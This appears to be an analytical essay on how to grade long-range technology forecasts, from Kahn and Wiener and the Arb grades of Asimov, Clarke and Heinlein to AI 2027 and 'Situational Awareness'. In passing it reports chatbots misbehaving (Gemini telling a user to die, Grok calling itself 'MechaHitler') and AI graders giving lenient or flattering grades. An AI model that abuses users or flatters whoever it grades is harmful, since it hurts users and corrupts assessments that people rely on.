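The assessors agreed completely on five statements, all about convincing virtual reality or remote presence, and marked them all false. They disagreed most (standard deviation 1.7) about the claim that computers are everywhere, so a student not having one "is rarely an issue". An assessor could easily call this true if thinking of a well-funded American school, but false if thinking of poorer families.

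The same marks give different results depending on how they are combined. The 12% in the table is the share of all marks that were "true". Luu averaged the marks for each statement and found that only three of the 105 averages (3%) round to "true". Averaging also lowers the share that was clearly false from 52% to 30%.

The 12% is probably close to what a typical assessor thought, since 24 of the 34 marked every statement. Luu considers the figure meaningless, partly because assessors could skip statements, but that seems too harsh. Averaging makes it very hard for a statement to count as true. If 27 assessors call a statement true and seven call it false, its average is 1.8, which rounds only to "weakly true". The 3% is therefore best understood as the share of statements that nearly every assessor called true.

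### A hundred technologies for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the method. Eight experts independently gave each forecast a mark from 1 to 5:

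1. "Bingo", for a truly remarkable prediction that came true.
2. "Okay", for a good prediction that came true.
3. "Not Yet".
4. "Oops", for one that was just wrong.
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

A forecast counted as accurate if the experts' average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of forecasts met that threshold. The experts differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded forecasts, such as one about satellites broadcasting directly to homes, and least on ones like "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills".

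The scale is flawed because it mixes accuracy with how impressive the forecast was. If seven experts say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. If one of the seven says "Bingo" instead, the average is exactly 2 and the forecast passes, although the same number of experts think it came true. A correct but unimpressive forecast therefore needs more agreement to pass than an impressive one.

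It is also unclear whether 45% is a good result. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so there is no baseline. He thinks Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, since they said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They also gave odds as high as five to one in favour, or 83%, to innovations on a second, "less likely" list, which implies even more confidence in the first. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, agrees about the hit rate and accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks that getting 40–50% of interesting long-range predictions right is respectable.

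### Three science-fiction writers

Karnofsky, who was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, also asked the research firm Arb to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their fiction, not for being right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and marked each prediction as correct, incorrect, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assumed the author's average time horizon.

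Arb also rated the predictions' difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 ("prescient", with no trend to go on). The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5. The first two percentage columns exclude ambiguous cases and near misses.

| Author | All predictions | Difficult predictions | All, counting ambiguous cases and near misses as wrong |
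|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 48% | 35% |
| Clarke | 47% | 58% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 6% | 28% |

The difficulty marks change the comparison between Asimov and Heinlein. They tie on the easier predictions, with 13 of 31 correct for Asimov and 18 of 43 for Heinlein, or 42% each. The whole gap between them comes from the difficult predictions, where Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17.

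However, Asimov and Clarke both did oddly better on difficult predictions than on easy ones. The numbers are small, so this may be luck. But the graders already knew what had happened, and people normally use "prescient" for predictions that came true. Someone who didn't know the outcome would be a better judge of difficulty, but such a person would be hard to find for well-known outcomes, such as whether people have visited Mars.

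*Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) sums up Arb's results by saying the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Other graders have given Heinlein more extreme verdicts. Justin Rye found his predictions for 2000 laughably inaccurate, while *Robert Heinlein’s famous predictions* calls the same list, on the whole, "both bold and accurate".

Arb offered to pay readers who found mistakes. One reader objected to the hit Arb gave Heinlein for predicting that a giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb changed the mark to ambiguous and paid the reader, who still thought the prediction was a complete miss. They also disagreed about Heinlein's claim, from around 1950, that interplanetary travel is "yours when you pay for it". Arb took this to mean cheap commercial trips and marked it wrong. The reader thought it meant that money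 was the only obstacle, and would have marked it right. Arb published its marks and logged the objections, so anyone can recount the score.

### Rules for grading

These cases suggest some rules for anyone who grades a scenario:

1. Use several graders. With the spread of opinion on Armstrong's second panel, the average of three graders' marks has a standard error of about 0.56 points on the five-point scale, and it takes about 15 graders to get this down to 0.25. More graders won't remove a bias that they share, which is a concern when most of them come from the same online forum.
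2. Write the rubric first. It should say how much grace a date gets, how common something must be, and what happens to a sentence that is half right. On the State of AI Report's latest count of its own predictions, the hit rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing and 67% if they count in full.
3. Give each grader the claims in a different random order. CXO Advisory's *Guru Grades*, which graded 6,582 stock market forecasts, says that its graders may have become a little stricter with experience. In a fixed order, the later claims would suffer for this.
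4. Hide the author's name. Armstrong's assessors all knew that they were grading Kurzweil. A grader could mix his statements with other people's, reworded in a neutral style, although some would still be easy to recognise.
5. Let somebody else collect the evidence. Some graders may not know that a technology exists, and an author may think it is more widespread than it is. If everyone sees the same market data, the remaining disagreements are about wording.
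6. Mark correctness, difficulty and vagueness separately. Fye (2013) rated how much interpretation technology forecasts needed before anyone could measure them, which lets readers check whether an author's hits are mostly the vague ones.
7. Publish every grader's marks, including the disagreements.

Hindsight bias remains a problem under all of these rules, because every grader knows what happened. Armstrong tried to limit it by instructing graders to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. This test at least rules out predictions that nobody could have understood in time.

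### AI systems as graders

AI could make large grading panels cheap, and on clear-cut questions it already grades about as well as people. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people checked 400 short answers against reference answers without seeing the marks Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had given. Corrected for chance, Gemini's agreement with the two people was 0.97 and 0.93 out of 1, and their agreement with each other was 0.95.

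The verdict depends more on the grader when labels are loosely defined. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), people and an AI grader judged whether chatbots had inappropriately agreed with their users. The AI flagged all 131 answers that most of the people flagged, but also 24 of the other 168. Its agreement with the majority also depended on how much the people agreed with each other. If an AI were equally generous in judging which predictions came true, a scenario with a 44% hit rate would appear to have a 52% hit rate.

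The most direct test on old predictions is small. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had two OpenAI models from 2024 redo Arb's work on a newspaper article by Asimov. GPT-4o extracted between 6 and 17 predictions on different runs, and o1 between 12 and 17. In a typical run, the models found ten predictions that matched Arb's and gave seven of them the same score. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so 70% may overstate the agreement. Nobody knows how often two people would have agreed on the same ten, but the human judges in Lehner's study of intelligence forecasts agreed 79% of the time.

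People already use AI to grade loose predictions without a rubric. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, a forecaster asked three AI assistants for grades. One prediction was that Google would "consolidate" its lead in AI video and lead in AI world building. ChatGPT gave it 8 out of 10 but noted that Google's rivals had narrowed the gap. A stricter grader might object that Google's lead had shrunk, not consolidated. The forecaster also told the assistants whose predictions they were, so the grades may be flattering.

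AI graders may also be too willing to reach a verdict. Bosse and colleagues report that FutureSearch's automatic resolver caught only one of the three questions their human expert would have annulled. Three cases are weak evidence, but the problem could be worse for scenarios, which contain far more vague claims than a set of carefully written questions.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that when many people rely on the same model, its interpretation of an ambiguous phrase spreads to all of them, usually without the procedures that let people contest a ruling by a court or other institution. Running one model 15 times is therefore a poor substitute for 15 graders. It would be more useful for several different models to list the plausible readings of each claim before seeing the evidence, then grade the claim under each reading. Claims whose grade changes with the reading could go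 to a human panel.

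## How have detailed AI scenarios fared when graded?

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It describes AI's progress year by year from 2022 to 2026, with enough specific claims for other people to grade it line by line. People have since graded *AI 2027* and "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027, in the same way.

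### The 2021 scenario

*Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far*, the post that compared a person's extraction of claims with an AI model's, also grades 35 claims for 2022–2024. Its author graded them in about an hour, less than two minutes per claim, mostly by intuition with an occasional web search.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
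| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The post's own total row lists eight ambiguous claims and six wrong ones. The row adds up to only 33 claims, the number the grader had found by hand, so it may have been written before the AI model found two more.

The hit rate is 54%, or 67% with half credit for ambiguous claims, and it falls from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader used Arb's scale, which gives a claim 2 if it is right, 1 if ambiguous and 0 if wrong. The post gives an average of 1.43, though the table implies 1.34. Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 on the same scale, but the comparison isn't fair because his predictions were made 36 years ahead on average.

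Some of the marks are unreliable. The grader changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. One of the claims that most impressed the grader was that the largest training run by 2024 would use about $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, but the evidence cited was a model trained with one-fourteenth as many. A commenter then pointed out that Grok-2 had used about $3 \times 10^{25}$, which is close enough for the claim to deserve its mark, though the original evidence didn't support it.

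The AI model, OpenAI's o3-mini, did worse at grading than at extraction. It had no web search and graded only the claims for 2022 and 2023. Its marks differed from the person's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. If that average covers all 19 claims for those years, marking every claim right would have reduced the average difference to 0.47. The model also graded a prediction for 2030, although that year had not yet arrived.

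Kokotajlo reviewed his scenario in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He was most pleased with the order of events. In the scenario, programs that predict text become chatbots, the chatbots learn to write notes to themselves before answering, and groups of AI agents then check each other's work. All of this happened in roughly the years he predicted, though he says he was lucky with the exact dates.

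He expected companies to get there by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used maths, coding and web research instead. A grader who scores the two parts of the claim separately would count the agents as a hit and the training method as a miss. The miss deserves some weight because a forecaster who is right for the wrong reasons may not be right again.

The worst misses were about society and factories. New chip factories arrived more slowly than in the scenario, which also had AI propaganda dividing Americans so thoroughly that liberals and conservatives would be using separate technology by 2026. Kokotajlo accepts that he basically got the propaganda prediction wrong, but says the effect of bots might be exactly as large as he predicted without anyone realising. That could be true, but a scenario shouldn't get credit for an effect that nobody can detect.

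Graders can disagree about whether a prediction came true. One prediction was that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. The 2025 post lists it among the most impressive predictions, but Collier counts it among those that didn't happen, because companies did train some bigger models.

Collier, who found the 2021 scenario "frighteningly accurate", asked how much its accuracy should increase her trust in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo answered "not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more technological change, including AI systems that take over AI research. I think his answer is about right, but neither of them mentions a selection effect. People went back to the 2021 scenario partly because its author had become well known, and nobody is interviewing people whose scenarios went wrong and were forgotten.

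### A speed instead of a hit rate

The *AI 2027* team mainly grade their scenario by its pace multiplier. For a single measure, this is

$$m = \frac{\text{months of the story that reality has covered}}{\text{months that have passed}}.$$

For example, OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, six months after *AI 2027* came out. In the scenario, valuations reach that size in June, two or three months after publication, so the multiplier is between a third and a half.

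Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that overall progress was about 0.65 times as fast as the scenario predicted. The scenario's takeoff runs from the beginning to the end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the takeoff to between December 2027 and July 2029. They then moved it further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected the supply of chips and researchers to grow more slowly.

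A multiplier for the pace of progress has a clear advantage over counting hits when most of a scenario's claims depend on how fast AI improves, because it summarises what those claims have in common. It also shows how far events lag behind the scenario, whereas a hit rate would treat a claim that came true a month late like one that never came true.

However, it assumes that events are following the scenario's path. A delay could also grow or shrink. If the takeoff depends on AI reaching some level of skill at research, progress might run at 65% of the scenario's speed for two years and then speed up or stall.

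A multiplier below 1 doesn't mean the scenario failed, either. In *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the co-authors suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028. If the delay was spread evenly, someone who expected the events of mid-2027 to happen in mid-2028 should have expected a multiplier of about $27/39 = 0.69$, and someone who expected them in mid-2031 should have expected $27/75 = 0.36$. So 0.65 was close to the pace Kokotajlo expected when the scenario came out, and faster than his more cautious co-authors expected.

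### What goes into the average

The February figure combines measures that gave very different results:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can do | 1 | 1.04 or 0.66 |
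| Largest training run | Much larger than before | Probably no larger than GPT-4.5's |

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven had been exactly on schedule, the other eight would have averaged $(15 \times 0.75 - 7)/8 = 0.53$.

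Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure because they are most unsure how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. This seems reasonable, since chips are an input to AI progress and can arrive on schedule without AI progress being on schedule. They published both figures. Their choice made their scenario look less accurate, though it fit their forecasts, which had become slower during 2025.

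Coding tasks have two grades because the team's published graph of how task length would grow mistakenly showed a curve that their model hadn't produced. Real progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph and 1.04 times as fast as a central version of the model's curve. A grader assessing the published forecast should use 0.66, which compares progress with the curve readers saw. Someone deciding whether to trust the model has more reason to use 1.04.

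By July, new data had raised the overall figure to about 75%, according to a note that Lifland and Kokotajlo added to their post. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70–90% in the full update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also changed the method. They dropped the mid-2025 test scores and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, and they estimated separately how much public models and companies' internal models were speeding up research.

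Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but less sense for judging the scenario, because the disappointing coding score of mid-2025 is still a miss. It isn't obvious whether the change raised or lowered the average here, since some of the dropped predictions about computing power had done well. A grader could report one figure for the latest period and another for the whole period since the scenario was published.

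The range also affects the predicted dates. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a pace of 75% would bring the Automated Coder milestone in mid-2027. The same arithmetic gives about February 2027 for a pace of 90% and about September for 70%. Kokotajlo gave the multiplier very little weight in his own forecast, which he moved only one month earlier because of it.

Some of the scenario's claims aren't about speed, so the "70–90%" figure doesn't show how they fared. The chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and making chips a high priority. FutureSearch's retrospective looked for signs of this in April, before it was due. By August it was due, and Lifland and colleagues judged it more of a miss. They thought the scenario was about right to put Chinese models six months behind the best American ones, since one index showed a gap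 of about seven months.

### Measures that the authors came to doubt

Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up the research that improves AI software, was well behind the scenario in both gradings. But by early 2026 the authors had also lowered their original estimate of uplift in April 2025, the starting point for the comparison.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the scenario predicts that uplift will rise from 1.15 to 1.30 over some period, and its authors later conclude that it rose from 1.02 to 1.17. The multiplier is 0.13 when measured from the original starting point, because 1.17 is only 0.02 above 1.15 and the predicted rise was 0.15. It is 1 when measured from the revised starting point, because uplift rose by the full 0.15.

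Both calculations are correct, but they imply different futures. If progress is slow, the delay will keep growing, but if progress started further back and is moving at the predicted speed, it will stay the same number of months behind. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the pace "framing" less natural for uplift. Reporting the lag in months and the speed separately would be clearer.

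The forecasters' biggest error in August was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey they had chosen showed no progress, but AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure.

This is an awkward time to start doubting a measure. One commenter objected that the prediction was wrong in spirit as well as in letter, because most people had either not heard of the Hugging Face break-in or dismissed it as hype. The authors' sense that AI had become more prominent might just reflect the sort of people they talk to.

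One author replied that the scenario never had the public paying as much attention as it should, so the right comparison was with the modest rise in the story. The author agreed that people with no other information should trust the survey over the team's impressions, but suggested that other measures might have risen, such as the number of members of Congress talking about catastrophic AI risks. The author also suggested that public awareness perhaps shouldn't have been included in the average, because it doesn't make AI improve faster. The commenter accepted that last point and said they would grade public awareness separately.

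I agree with the commenter that public awareness is a poor guide to the speed of AI progress, and this was equally true before the survey results came in. It should count as a miss when grading the scenario, but it should not be used to forecast when AI will automate research. Any plan to use speeches in Congress next time should be stated before anyone counts them.

A footnote makes another prediction harder to grade. *AI 2027* says that by late 2025 there are no longer any incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. The footnote limits this claim to incidents that didn't seem to result from users encouraging the AI. In 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". This would look like an obvious miss without the footnote, but Lifland and Kokotajlo say that Grok's behaviour was partly prompted and partly its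 own.

The footnote was there from the beginning, so relying on it isn't post-hoc fitting. But it covers only cases where the user clearly did or clearly didn't cause the behaviour. A rule for mixed cases could have depended on whether the chatbot also behaved this way with users who weren't trying to provoke it. Without such a rule, the fairest options are to annul the claim or show the score both ways.

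Other qualitative predictions were easier to grade. The scenario's leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals, while Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead at 0–2 months. They gave themselves little credit for a passage about how companies write rules for their models' behaviour, because it was already true when they published it. They also thought they were right that companies would update models "frequently", but one reader took this to mean retraining every day or week and gave it a B or B-minus.

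### Behind in August and ahead in November

In November, Lifland and colleagues found that reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027* on one important measure. They calculated this from METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which implied that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

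A scenario can be both behind and ahead because "progress" covers several things. The August figure is an average that includes public opinion and company finances, while the November one covers only how much AI speeds up AI progress. Revenue seems to be ahead too. The scenario's leading company reaches $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, so the larger must have had at least $50 billion with five months to go.

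More surprisingly, the measure that is now ahead is closely related to uplift, which was well behind in August. Three months of progress probably can't explain the whole jump. The August grade used the authors' own estimates of uplift, while the November grade used METR's estimate for a single company, so the change in evidence presumably explains at least part of it.

The two numbers also measure different things. In the scenario, AI makes *software* research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, while the 1.7 applies to all progress, including progress from buying more chips. If software research accounts for half of all progress (an assumption for illustration), an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires software research to be 2.4 times as fast, since $0.5 + 0.5 \times 2.4 = 1.7$. That is well ahead of the scenario. But METR's uncertainty range includes an overall speed-up as low as 1.2, in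 which case software research would need to be only 1.4 times as fast. Software research in the scenario is already 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, so reality would be most of a year behind.

How much should a 4% surprise change someone's mind? Suppose a reader trusts the August model and gives a 4% chance to a true speed-up of at least 1.7. Suppose also that METR would publish an estimate this high half the time if the speed-up were that large, and a tenth of the time if it were smaller. The reader should now give the large speed-up a chance of

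$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.5}{0.04 \times 0.5 + 0.96 \times 0.1} \approx 17\%.$$

Lifland and colleagues went much further. They all now think AI able to replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such a large change makes sense only if they stopped trusting the August model or think METR is very unlikely to overestimate.

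They looked for what had gone wrong with the model, without reaching strong conclusions. They also kept using it, after discarding every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for the automated researcher is February 2027. The dates were later when they also required the futures to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. The surviving futures were very unlikely according to the model, so I would put more weight on the authors' simpler extrapolations, which mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

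The forecast dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in April 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes this partly to a lower requirement. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need to handle coding tasks that take a person three years, but Anthropic's Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one year. That is a reasonable basis for changing a forecast, but readers can't treat all of the movement as AI progress running faster or slower than expected.

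### Outside graders of *AI 2027*

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), one of the first outside checks, was more generous than the scenario's authors. It concluded in early October that the scenario's predictions for August had come true in September, "late by weeks, not months". The scenario was published at the start of April, so those predictions looked only about four months ahead. Four months of the story therefore took five, which gives a multiplier of 0.8. At that rate, events that the scenario puts in January 2027 would happen around June 2027.

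In the same month, Redwood Research estimated that progress was about four months behind the scenario. This implies that progress had covered two months of the story in six, a multiplier of only 0.33. With so little time elapsed, shifting the estimate by a few weeks changes the multiplier substantially.

The evidence for the one-month figure was also disputed:

- On the coding test, the post credits Anthropic's Opus 4.1 with 80% in August, while Lifland and Kokotajlo use 74.5% for the same model. A commenter pointed out that the higher scores came from letting the model make many attempts in parallel. From the scenario's starting point of 72%, the lower score covers 19% of the predicted gain and the higher one 62%.
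- On OSWorld, a test of using a computer, the scenario predicted 65%. The post counts a score of 62% in late September and one of 70% on October 3. But these were on a revised version of the test, on which one older model scored eight points higher than before and another scored seven points lower. The commenter thought the best score on the original version might be only about 56%.

The author replied that parallel attempts should count because the tests measure capability, not cost. That rule is defensible, but the scenario didn't specify it, and the grade for the coding test depends almost entirely on it.

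A more basic objection was that nobody had expected anything very different. One commenter thought that even a hardcore sceptic wouldn't have predicted a much larger error for 2025. Another, who described himself as roughly such a sceptic, said that his technical expectations didn't differ significantly from the scenario's until the start of 2027, when AI almost takes over AI research in the scenario. If so, the correct predictions for 2025 have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and are little evidence about the disputed part of the story.

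This goes a bit too far, because most forecasters expected slower progress than AI has made since. Todd found that only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. A good rule would have been to expect whatever they predicted for six months' time to take six to 18 months. Progress has run at 70–90% of the speed *AI 2027* predicted, so the scenario was also too optimistic, by a similar or smaller amount. Respondents to AI Digest's survey were closer than the scenario on the coding test, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half, while the scenario was nearly right about OpenAI's.

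The tracker of 53 claims, published a year after the scenario, uses a hit rate instead. It lists 27 claims (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. The share rises to 87% if the undecided claims are excluded.

The 51% is a share of claims and the 65% from February is a speed, so their similarity means very little, though the tracker's author considers them roughly in line. If every event in a scenario happened at 65% of the predicted speed, a strict grader could mark every dated claim wrong, while a lenient one could mark them all right once the events had happened.

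The tracker's labels may also hide delays. The author says most of the predictions about AI's abilities are running behind, yet only four of the 53 claims are labeled that way. Elsewhere, the author describes the OSWorld prediction as basically confirmed, just late, so a claim can apparently count as confirmed even if it came true after its predicted date. A separate label for late hits would fix this.

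All of these grades are less flattering than the ones Ray Kurzweil gave himself. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario more harshly than it was graded in the October check, which is some reason to trust them. However, they chose the measures, revised the baselines and decided what to drop, and a neutral grader might have chosen differently.

### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner's essay is a quantitative argument rather than a story, but it makes many predictions with dates. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, had Anthropic's Claude grade it in March 2026 and asked Google's Gemini to look for mistakes. In the resulting assessment, investment in computing and improvements in algorithms were ahead of the essay's predictions, test scores were about as predicted, and the US government's response was behind. The "shocking" leap in quality that Aschenbrenner described hadn't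 been felt.

Grading a prediction before its deadline is risky, as a revenue forecast shows. Aschenbrenner predicted that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and Harris marked this as falling short because the best figure was $60 billion. A commenter objected that this wasn't bad, especially as it wasn't yet April. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had $100 billion between them, so the prediction came true on time if it was about the whole industry, though by these figures it missed if it was about a single company. The later *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* was still using figures from the spring when it called revenue behind "on any of these accountings".

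That scorecard marks three of its eight predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as wrong. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade and the US would keep a lasting lead through secret algorithms. According to the scorecard, the best open Chinese models are about three to six months behind the leading proprietary ones and much cheaper.

A commenter thought this was a miss, but not a clear one, because open models were still well behind and investors were putting enormous sums into the leading companies. That investment suggested the companies had something others couldn't easily copy. The scorecard's author conceded that "open models will fade" and "secret algorithms give a lasting advantage" are separate claims, and that rejecting the first leaves the second open. But the author also argued that investors might be paying for companies to get there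 first, even if rivals can follow. If anyone can download a nearly equivalent model a few months later, secrecy only delays competitors.

The two of them mostly seem to disagree about which claim to grade. The claim that open models will fade is wrong, but the claim that the very best models will stay proprietary is right so far. Aschenbrenner cared about whether a lead of a few months is enough to matter in a race between the US and China, and the size of the gap doesn't settle that. Splitting the prediction into those three parts would have removed much of the dispute.

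The scorecard states that the claim will go back to "open" if the gap grows beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Having this condition in writing is good, but the threshold is demanding. Open models could fall a full year behind, two to four times the current gap, and the verdict would still be "wrong".

The arms race is even harder to grade. Harris wrote that competition between the two countries intensified as predicted. One commenter saw no evidence of an arms race, because Chinese companies mainly copied American models and hadn't produced a competitive chip. Another thought that Chinese companies had become much more competitive but that their government was hindering them by discouraging imports of Nvidia's chips. The grade seems to depend on whether "race" refers to the companies, the governments or both.

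Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, divides the predictions by subject. By May 2026, eight about technology and infrastructure had come true, such as electricity becoming the main constraint on AI, while eight about politics and economics had failed. Dubach argues that vivid stories with dates work well for predicting steady trends, such as investment in chips, but badly for things like elections. The equal counts shouldn't be taken too seriously, since the two-year scorecard covers different claims and lists only one as wrong.

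The other scenarios partly fit the same pattern. The grader of "What 2026 Looks Like" had the impression that its technical claims were more accurate than its social ones, and two of the clearest errors in *AI 2027* concern the Chinese government and public opinion. But the tracker lists several of that scenario's predictions about security and the US government as having come true early, which is partial evidence against the pattern.
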